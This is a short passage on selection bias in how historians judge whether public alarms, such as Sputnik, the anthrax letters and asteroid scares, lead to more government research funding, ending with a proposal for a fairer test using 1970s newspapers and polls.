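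Suppose 20 alarms occur in a century and 5 lead to more research funding. Historians write about all 5 successes but only 1 of the 15 failures. A reader who looks up past alarms will find 6 cases and conclude that alarms lead to more funding five times out of six, when the true rate is one in four.

Success stories can hide earlier failures. Histories of biodefence concentrate on the billions that came after the anthrax letters, but Clinton's earlier requests for money were an alarm too, and they were rejected. The 2005 asteroid law looks like a failure if judged by the asteroid budget of 2009, but a success by 2019's.

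People can also credit an alarm with growth that was already under way. NSF's budget would probably have kept rising without Sputnik, and plans for astronaut missions accounted for part of the rise in asteroid funding after Chelyabinsk.

For a fairer test, researchers could use old newspapers and opinion polls to list every technological or natural danger that alarmed Americans in, say, the 1970s. Only then would they look up what the government spent on each one over the next ten years.
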